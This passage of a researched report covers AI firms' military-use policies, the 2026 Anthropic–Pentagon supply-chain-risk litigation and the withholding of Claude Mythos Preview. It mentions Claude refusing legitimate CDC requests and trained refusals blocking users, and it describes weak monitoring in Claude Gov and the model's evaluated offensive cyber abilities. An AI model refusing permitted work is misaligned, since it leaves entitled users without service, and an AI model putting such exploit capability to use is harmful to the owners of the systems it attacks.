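| OpenAI | No "weapons development" or "military and warfare" | January 2024: dropped "military and warfare" | No harming people, no developing or using weapons |
| Anthropic | One usage policy, with no exception for intelligence agencies | June 2024: allowed selected agencies to do foreign intelligence analysis | No designing or using weapons, no censorship, disinformation or malicious cyber operations |
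| Meta | No military, warfare or espionage uses of Llama | November 2024: exempted US defence agencies and their contractors, and those of four allies | Ban for everyone else |
| Google | No weapons, no surveillance that violates international norms | February 2025: dropped both | A promise to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights |

OpenAI removed its ban on military use on 10 January 2024, in a general rewrite of its usage policy. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed the removal, which OpenAI had not announced. Niko Felix, a spokesman, said the company wanted rules that were easier to remember and apply, and that the ban on weapons also covered military users. OpenAI later told Army Technology that it was already helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop tools for securing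 open-source software, and that the old wording might have forbidden this. That is a reasonable defence of an exception for cybersecurity, but OpenAI removed the whole clause.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers in 2022 about the risks of military use, objected that the new policy put legality ahead of safety. She pointed out that much of what armies do is lawful and that language models produce false statements, so using them in war could lead to imprecise operations and more civilian deaths. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, argued that a ban confined to weapons would let OpenAI supply the command systems around a weapon while claiming to have nothing to do with the weapon itself. The Intercept acknowledged that nothing OpenAI sold at the time could plausibly kill anyone directly.

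Anthropic kept its general policy and wrote exceptions into contracts. These let agencies use Claude, for example, to uncover sabotage campaigns or to warn of military activity early enough for diplomacy to work. In its announcement, Anthropic limited the exceptions to models at ASL-2, then the level of all its models. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* reported that Anthropic also began offering Claude to intelligence and defence agencies through government contractors. One of these was Palantir, a data-analysis company with a large defence business. In 2025, Anthropic still listed Palantir among the ways for agencies to use Claude on their own secure systems.

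By June 2025 Anthropic had built Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers only. Agencies were already using them in classified settings, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases AI models exclusive to US national security customers* (2025). Anthropic was founded on worries about AI, yet it says it was the first company to put frontier models on the government's classified networks, a claim repeated in Harris and Cho's analysis for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. It relied on contract terms to control how the models were used there. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) still makes any exception depend on "Anthropic's judgment" that the safeguards are adequate.

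Meta's ban had covered "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" and espionage, as quoted by NDTV. After the exemption of November 2024, the same use of Llama could be allowed or forbidden depending on which side the user was on. Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents, while Scale AI was adapting it to plan operations and find adversaries' vulnerabilities. Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir were also partners. Meta was itself an investor in Scale AI (Fortune, 2024).

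Google dropped its weapons pledge on 4 February 2025. In *Responsible AI*, a Google blog post, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika wrote that AI had become as widespread as mobile phones and that democracies should lead its development amid global competition. They did not mention the pledge. In the same post, they announced a stricter safety framework, which now addressed the risk of an AI system deliberately undermining human control. When Bloomberg's reporters asked about the missing passage, a spokesperson sent them the blog post (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). Three senators then wrote to chief executive Sundar Pichai, complaining that the new principles gave no guidance on which technologies Google would or would not develop and asking whether it was already working on weapons (Senator Markey's office, 2025).

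### The July 2025 contracts beside revenue

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a task over many steps. The announcement listed warfighting, intelligence and office systems as areas of use (CDAO, 2025). It also listed the Maven Smart System, which shares its name with the project Google had left, among the platforms through which staff could use AI models.

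The contracts run for two years, according to *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025). Each company would receive at most $100 million a year if the money were spread evenly. OpenAI's finance chief put its run rate (current revenue projected over a full year) at over $20 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic's figures below come from its prospectus and from Harris and Cho.

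| Revenue measure | Revenue | Full $200 million as a share | $100 million a year as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, run rate, end of 2025 | over $20 billion | under 1% | under 0.5% |
| Anthropic, revenue in 2025 | $4.59 billion | 4.4% | 2.2% |
| Anthropic, run rate, February 2026 | $14 billion | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Anthropic, run rate, May 2026 | over $47 billion | under 0.5% | under 0.25% |

These shares are upper limits, because a ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend, not what it has paid. Meta was not among the four, and it lets developers use Llama free of charge. Direct income is therefore a weak explanation for the change in policy, though a stronger one for Anthropic in 2025 than the later figures suggest. Expected income may explain more, since Google's sales team had expected a $15 million contract to lead to something much larger.

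### What else the companies stood to gain

Google and Meta gave the defence of democracy as their main reason. Clegg argued that China and other rivals were racing to develop open models, and that a global standard for such models would emerge "whether the United States engages or not". He was applying to war the argument on which OpenAI and Anthropic were founded. Some executives probably believe it, but Meta would also profit if Llama became the standard. The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, had already made a similar argument by the time Google left Maven, comparing the race for AI with the race for nuclear weapons in the 1940s. Models had become far more useful by 2024, which may explain why the argument was more persuasive then.

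The argument that democracies should lead in AI does not explain why Google dropped its limit on surveillance, because a democracy can lead without surveillance that violates international norms. Google's best answer is that governments and standards bodies had since written common principles for AI, which made a company's own list less necessary. But those principles restrict Google less than its own list did.

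The companies also wanted access to officials. Felix said OpenAI had changed its policy partly to gain "the ability to have these discussions" about national security work. When Anthropic announced its intelligence exceptions, it also announced that the British government's AI Safety Institute had tested a model before release, and said that working with governments was essential to a safe transition to advanced AI. Seeking access is a respectable motive for a company that wants officials to understand the dangers, though the same access also helps it sell and lobby.

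The evidence that developers sought political protection is weaker. AFP reported in Fortune (2025) that Google had revised its principles weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration. The timing suggests a link, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all changed their rules under President Biden. Nor did a contract guarantee protection. Despite Anthropic's contract, the Pentagon labelled the company a security risk in 2026 in a dispute over limits on the use of its models.

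There is better evidence that developers hoped for wider government sales, because Google's staff wrote about this in emails they did not expect the public to read. They valued Maven for the cloud contracts and security clearances it might bring. In 2025 the Pentagon said it was working with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to bring AI to the whole federal government. xAI announced its award and said at the same time that its products were available for purchase, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). The resulting sales are hard to measure. Apart from the Pentagon award, Harris and Cho found only one Anthropic contract in the federal spending database, worth $18,960, but sales through partners such as Amazon and Palantir may not appear there under Anthropic's name.

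### Why the staff lost their leverage

In 2018 Google's management feared losing engineers. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, told Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that a protest would be less effective now because layoffs had weakened employees and companies hoped that AI might replace some of them. Google had also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which made it harder for employees to organise.

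The technology had also changed. Maven was a custom product, so the people building it knew what it was for and could refuse. Office workers and armed forces can both use a general-purpose model such as Gemini, so the people who improve it can't easily prevent the military from using their work. A researcher at Google DeepMind told Fortune that staff had long taken pride in "doing AI for good", and that their improvements might now help harm people without enough oversight. When nearly 600 employees signed a letter against a new Pentagon agreement in 2026, Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

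## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on use

Google gave up a military contract in 2018 because its engineers objected, but at Anthropic the objection came from the company's leaders, who refused a demand from the Pentagon in February 2026. The dispute was over whether the Pentagon could use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a person making the decision. The government responded by trying to cut Anthropic off from all federal business and from every defence contractor. Courts have since disagreed on whether the government could treat the refusal as a security risk.

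### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Anthropic and the Pentagon had good relations until autumn 2025. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov since March of that year and had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was already looser than its public one, allowing offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It still forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had not treated either ban as a security risk.

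Talks about putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform changed this. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause letting the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. He headed that part of his memorandum "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

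Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he thought Claude could not yet operate them reliably, and mistakes could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". For example, the law might let an agency hold many scattered records about a person because no official would have time to read them together, but a model could do that for millions of people. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

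The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the bans would have made little practical difference to it, and Anthropic would have lost little by trusting it. The argument was about who had the final say over Claude's use, which made it harder to settle than a disagreement over a particular operation.

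From December to early March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Lin found their emails consistently respectful, but both sides were blunter in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI within democracies, and Hegseth said the Pentagon would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

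When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, which can bar its products from government contracts. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that would let him declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since Hegseth would be calling the same company both a danger to national security and essential to it.

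Amodei answered publicly two days later that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

### From a deadline to a ban

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation on X. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on work unrelated to defence. The government's lawyers later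 conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to impose this ban.

Civilian agencies obeyed quickly. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform that day. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP", and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use Claude, though none of the three agencies had complained about the model.

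Hegseth signed the formal determinations afterwards, on 3 March, under 10 U.S.C. 3252, a procurement statute for military systems, and 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and told them to extend the ban to contractors' work for the military.

The reasoning came from a four-page memorandum that Michael had written the day before, so the official who had negotiated with Anthropic also assessed the risk it posed. For designations under section 3252, the Pentagon's own regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to provide an assessment. On the morning of 4 March, after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying "I think we are very close here". It is hard to see why he would have written that if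 he thought the company might sabotage American weapons. The message makes more sense if the designation was meant to apply pressure, or if nobody had coordinated the negotiation with the punishment.

The Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

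### The Pentagon's case

Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, and Congress can outlaw a use of AI it considers dangerous, but neither can easily change a software supplier's terms of service. The America First Policy Institute, the only outside group to file a brief for the government in the Washington case, built its argument on this point. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the institute says decisions about war must remain with officials who answer to the president and the people. It also argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything.

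The practical argument is that a refusal at the wrong moment could kill people. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a ban. A commander facing an attack may not have time for the call. And if Anthropic had trained the model to refuse a kind of request, the model could refuse without anyone at the company deciding that it should. During 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, but the episode shows that a safeguard meant for one group of users can block another.

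Testing reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. Suppose the Pentagon tries 1,000 realistic requests and Claude refuses none. By a standard statistical rule, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (3 ÷ 1,000), at 95% confidence. At that rate, a system that made 10,000 requests a day would get about 30 refusals a day. Real operations may also differ from the tests in ways nobody foresaw. According to Fortune's *Judge* (2026), government lawyers argued at a hearing in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't check them as it would a piece of hardware.

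Michael's memorandum also made a weaker argument, that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government led with this argument for a time. Anthropic answered with sworn evidence that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, that the model doesn't change on its own, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every replacement before approving it. The government did not dispute this evidence, and it conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The evidence refutes the claim of remote sabotage, but an installed model may still refuse a request.

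### Anthropic's case

Anthropic relied on the same uncertainty. In the example above, the 1,000 tests that can't rule out a 0.3% rate of refusals also can't rule out a 0.3% rate of wrong targets. Thirty mistaken identifications a day would be intolerable in a weapon that fires without human approval. If the Pentagon can't predict how Claude will behave, it has a reason to keep a person in charge of any weapon that uses Claude. A supplier also sees failures across many kinds of use, so it may know its product's weaknesses better than a buyer does. Amodei told Michael that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

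The company's second argument was about a supplier's freedom to refuse terms. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose its supplier, so Anthropic did not need to claim a right to a military contract. It objected to punishment that extended to its other customers. A firm that risks only one contract by refusing a term can decide whether the principle is worth the money. If it might also lose its civilian customers, it has much less freedom to refuse, and so do other suppliers that see what happens to it.

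The argument that Claude is too unreliable is strong for weapons but weaker for surveillance. If Claude became reliable enough, the only remaining objection to surveillance would be the gap in the law. The Pentagon can fairly reply that Congress should close that gap. Anthropic answers that it need not sell its product for a harmful use in the meantime. That is a reasonable position for a private company, although it leaves Anthropic to decide what counts as "mass" surveillance.

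The bans were also hard to enforce. Commercial Claude runs alongside programs that detect harmful activity and can sometimes block it. In Claude Gov, a similar monitor only records risk scores and can't affect the model's answers. Anthropic can't see those scores or the Pentagon's prompts. Lin concluded that the usage policy for military work was purely a contractual limit, which the company could not enforce technologically. Such a contract gives officials a reason to refuse prohibited uses and gives Anthropic a claim if it learns of a breach, but it can't stop a customer from breaching it in secret.

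### Why the two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because each law has its own route to judicial review. On 26 March Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors and the designation under section 3252. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains vital AI during a war.

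Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. She struck down the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's order to contractors, and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She rejected only the claim that the president had breached the separation of powers and the claims against agencies that had done nothing or taken only interim steps. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it, while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

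| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 (Lin) | 41 U.S.C. 4713 (D.C. Circuit majority) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the threat | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Hostile intent needed | Yes | No |
| View of Anthropic's limits | Open contract terms, with no sign of planned sabotage | Restrictions trained into Claude could make it fail |
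| Free speech | The government punished criticism | The Pentagon acted over a contract |
| Outcome | Anthropic won | The designation stands |

Much of the disagreement comes from the wording of the laws. An "adversary" who subverts a system intends harm, but someone can manipulate a product for innocent reasons. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Katsas held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks. On this reading, the company's reasons did not matter. The majority accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive, so the two courts could agree about Anthropic's intentions and still reach different results on the designations.

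The courts also read parts of the evidence differently. Lin considered the bans purely contractual. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The two views can be partly reconciled, because Anthropic can't alter a model that the Pentagon has installed but could train a future one to refuse more. Lin's answer to that concern was that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model and tests it first.

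Lin and the appeals court also gave different accounts of Anthropic's response to a military operation. Lin recorded that an unnamed Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software supplier, had questioned a use of Claude, and that Amodei had then assured the Pentagon, before the designation, that Anthropic had no objection. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. If both describe the same episode, the appeals court gave more weight to the original objection and Lin to its withdrawal. The appeals court also thought the law required it to resolve ambiguities about national security in the government's favour, and it asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable.

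The rulings on free speech are harder to reconcile, since both courts reasoned from Anthropic's earlier good relations with the government. Lin noted that the Pentagon had accepted the usage restrictions for two years without seeing any danger, so the restrictions alone could not explain the punishment. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without retaliation, so its speech could not explain the punishment either. But Anthropic's refusal became final and public in the same week, so timing alone can't show whether the refusal or the publicity provoked the response.

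The officials' words support Lin's view. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael listed its hostility "through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The breadth of the first orders also supports her view, because cutting off civilian agencies does not protect a weapon from a faulty model. She also pointed to the government's continuing talks with Anthropic about its newer model, Mythos, which the National Security Agency was reportedly using by April. However, the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower measure. The Pentagon might have excluded Claude from defence work simply because it wanted the model out of its own systems, even if Amodei had never given an interview.

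Both laws also require the government to consider whether a less drastic measure would be enough. Lin found only boilerplate on this point, with no discussion of any alternative. The appeals court accepted that a "clean break" spared the Pentagon a slow, uncertain system-by-system review of Claude. It doubted that the label had done much more harm than an ordinary termination on the same grounds would have, and noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion.

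### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Henderson thought the majority had ignored the words around "manipulate" in the statute. The word comes after references to sabotage and malicious functions, so in her view it should cover only similarly hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The disagreement does not follow party lines neatly, since a Democratic president appointed Lin but a Republican, George H. W. Bush, appointed Henderson.

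Lawyers for contractors have considered how the ruling might apply to ordinary businesses. Commentators in the National Law Review suggest that a company selling online software could qualify as a risk because it can cut off customers who do not pay. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company could qualify for refusing to send staff into a war zone without protection. These examples show that how widely the law is used now depends heavily on officials' restraint, although the government has not tried to use it this way and a court might still find such a designation unreasonable.

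Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, by the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that reaches nearly every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also objected that it had no chance to respond before the designation. The majority had called the procedural failings harmless because a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind. A problem with this reasoning is that it weakens a company's right to a fair process when an official has firmly decided in advance.

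A week later 17 former national security officials filed a brief in support of Anthropic. They had served under presidents of both parties and included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and the former national security advisers Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice. Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he formally made it, which the officials called "the hallmark of pretext", MeriTalk reported. They also argued that the ruling would weaken security, because the government would lose access to advanced models and developers would be discouraged from building safeguards. This second argument deserves attention because the Pentagon had claimed to speak for security, and these officials had run much of the country's security apparatus.

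On 18 November, the government opposed the rehearing and said the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full-court rehearings are rare, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this petition has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling.

No decision on the petition had been reported by early December, so the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but could not enforce Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. The boundary between the two is unclear in practice. For instance, a contractor may not know whether it can keep an accounting tool built on Claude if the tool also handles defence work. Steptoe noted in October that the Pentagon had still not posted the formal exclusion order it needs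 to apply the ban broadly.

The two sides were no closer by 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, when Michael said on CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. He said Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, which goes well beyond the two restrictions Anthropic was defending in February. His description sounds closer to the company's general usage policy, which bans designing or using weapons, than to its last offer to the Pentagon.

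### What OpenAI, Google and xAI did

OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the order against Anthropic. The agreement relied partly on a "safety layer". In a memo to his staff the same day, which The Information later published, Amodei called the layer "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about the terms. He was writing about a competitor that had just replaced Anthropic, so his account is not impartial and isn't enough to establish how well the layer works.

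The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a March brief supporting Anthropic that some OpenAI and Google employees filed in their personal capacities. In a separate brief in California, 38 people working on AI argued that the government's actions would discourage experts from debating the risks openly. Unlike the Google employees who opposed Maven, the signatories were defending another company's right to refuse. The briefs put no direct commercial pressure on the signatories' employers and did not stop the Pentagon from signing more suppliers.

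Harris and Cho reported that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. Anthropic, which had been the first on those networks, was not among them. Hegseth's January memorandum required the "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. If officials followed it, the eight companies accepted the condition that Anthropic had refused.

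The companies' public rules offer limited guidance here because a contract can override them. Anthropic, for example, had already made exceptions for intelligence agencies. A company that accepts all lawful uses can still train its models to refuse some requests or put filters around them, but it can no longer object that a lawful use breaks the contract.

| Form of limit | How it restrains the customer | Main weakness |
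|---|---|---|
| Named bans in a contract, as Anthropic wanted | The supplier can object or withdraw after a breach | The supplier may never learn of the breach |
| "All lawful uses" clause | The customer must obey existing law | The law may not cover what AI makes possible |
| Training or filters, such as a "safety layer" | The system refuses or blocks a request when it is made | It may miss harmful requests or block legitimate ones |

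The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes relying on technical safeguards legally risky. The majority objected most to the restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude. A rival that signs the Pentagon's clause and relies on technical safeguards is also shaping what its product will do, which the majority's reasoning could treat as manipulation. That rival might face more legal risk than a company whose limits exist only in writing. Officials are unlikely to pursue a supplier they are happy with, but the supplier then depends on their goodwill and has less reason to add safeguards they would dislike.

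Competition also weakened Anthropic's bargaining position. Hegseth could tell Amodei that other suppliers had raised no such concerns, and within hours OpenAI's agreement showed that at least one of them was willing to sign. If several developers had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept the limits or do without the leading models. Any one company could still have gained by dropping the limits, as in the earlier example of two companies, and an agreement among competitors on what to refuse a customer might have raised antitrust problems.

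### Lost business and new users

The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, including the July 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic told Lin's court that, if the government's measures stood in full, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other military-related customers, and "multiple billions of dollars" of total revenue in 2026. A loss of $3 billion would equal about 18% of the company's revenue for the first half of the year. In November Anthropic was still claiming billions in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but no court has verified the figure.

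The documented losses are smaller. One partner, whose contract was worth several million dollars a year to Anthropic, replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. More than a hundred business customers wrote to ask what the measures meant for them. Many defence contractors reviewed their use of Claude and looked for ways to end it. These reports come from Anthropic's side of a lawsuit in which it had to show harm, but the government did not dispute them.

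The dispute also attracted users. On 28 February, the day after the president's order, Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store, and some people reportedly uninstalled ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's agreement. App rankings reflect recent downloads, so they don't show how many of the new users stayed or paid. Anthropic's revenue run rate more than tripled between February and May, but since most of its customers pay for usage, free downloads could explain little of that growth.

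The government cited Anthropic's growth as evidence that the label had caused no real stigma. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had suspended most of the measures from late March. Growth also doesn't show what the company would have earned without the dispute. Even if Anthropic had lost $2 billion a year in sales, its run rate would still have more than tripled. The figures do show that the measures, as applied, did not cripple Anthropic, which had feared that the full set would.

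Anthropic could afford to refuse because the Pentagon was a small customer and commercial demand was rising fast. A specialised defence supplier that refused might have lost most of its income. Anthropic still treated the conflict as a financial risk in its prospectus, and Michael's CNBC appearance on the second day of trading reminded investors of it. The shares had closed at $97.17 on the first day and traded at about $87.63 before the market opened on the second. They had already fallen a long way from the first day's peak of $115.10, so the drop can't be attributed to his remarks.

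## Claude Mythos, withheld by its maker and then stopped by the government

A developer that fears what customers might do with a model can restrict its use by contract, as Anthropic tried with the Pentagon, or decline to sell it. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Nine weeks later it began selling a successor to the public. Three days later it switched the successor off worldwide in response to a government order.

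### GPT-2, the precedent

Seven years earlier, in February 2019, OpenAI had held back GPT-2, a text generator trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications", such as spam and fake news. It released a much smaller version as "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

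Critics accused OpenAI of generating hype. A former OpenAI intern discussed the accusation in KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). In 2016 the intern had searched an older model's output for one plausible sentence, and was shocked by how good GPT-2's text was. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, argued for release at a time when researchers were increasingly building on each other's large models. The Gradient also published a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which defended the decision to withhold the full model, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce.

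In May 2019 OpenAI replaced its refusal to release the full GPT-2 model with what it called a staged release. According to MIT Technology Review, it had first released a version 8% of the full size, then one about a quarter of the full size, while selected research institutions studied the full model. Others followed OpenAI's example for a while. OpenAI reported that the software company Hugging Face decided not to release the large GPT-2 model, and that the researchers behind GROVER, a similar system, withheld its largest versions.

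OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 that November. Other developers had published larger models since August, so holding it back would have protected very little by then. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule anyway to give future developers a complete test case of a staged release. The company lost few sales by waiting, because it had hardly any products. GPT-2 shows that a developer can release a model in stages, but it doesn't show what a developer would do if waiting lost it a lot of money.

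### Why Anthropic held Mythos Preview back

Waiting was potentially much more expensive for Anthropic. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 7 April, announced that Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another had gone undetected through five million runs of automated testing.

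Anthropic expected other developers, some of whom might be careless, to have similar models before long. It wanted the people who maintain important software to fix its flaws before then. It did not plan to put Mythos Preview on general sale, but it hoped to sell models of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It would first try new safeguards on a less capable Opus model. Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company had never before published a model card without selling the model.

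Anthropic gave defenders access to the model through Project Glasswing. Its partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words that the model reads) and $125 per million output tokens (those it writes). Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned.

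The credits were generous to an open-source project, but at list price they equalled only about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and serving the model presumably cost less than the list price. Anthropic also chose who counted as a defender. Amazon and Google, both shareholders, received a tool that many smaller companies with equally vulnerable software could not get. Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem when it suggested that an independent body might eventually be the right one to run such work.

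### What the British government measured

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, provided the best outside evidence on Mythos Preview. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, the model had to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

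The second kind was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed to complete another simulation, built around industrial equipment.

The institute later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 completions of the 32 steps is weak evidence of improvement by itself. By Fisher's exact test, two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. The newer version's success on the industrial simulation makes a real improvement more likely.

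These networks were easier to attack than many real ones. Nobody was defending them, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems without human help, but that nobody could yet say how it would perform against strong defences.

In the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, matching Mythos Preview's first result. Anthropic described GPT-5.5 as publicly available. Anthropic had therefore been right that rivals would soon catch up, but withholding Mythos Preview had kept this level of ability scarce for only a few weeks. The test doesn't show how much of this ability ordinary customers could use, since OpenAI may block dangerous requests in the version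 it sells.

### One model sold as two products

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model but differ in their safeguards and in who may use them.
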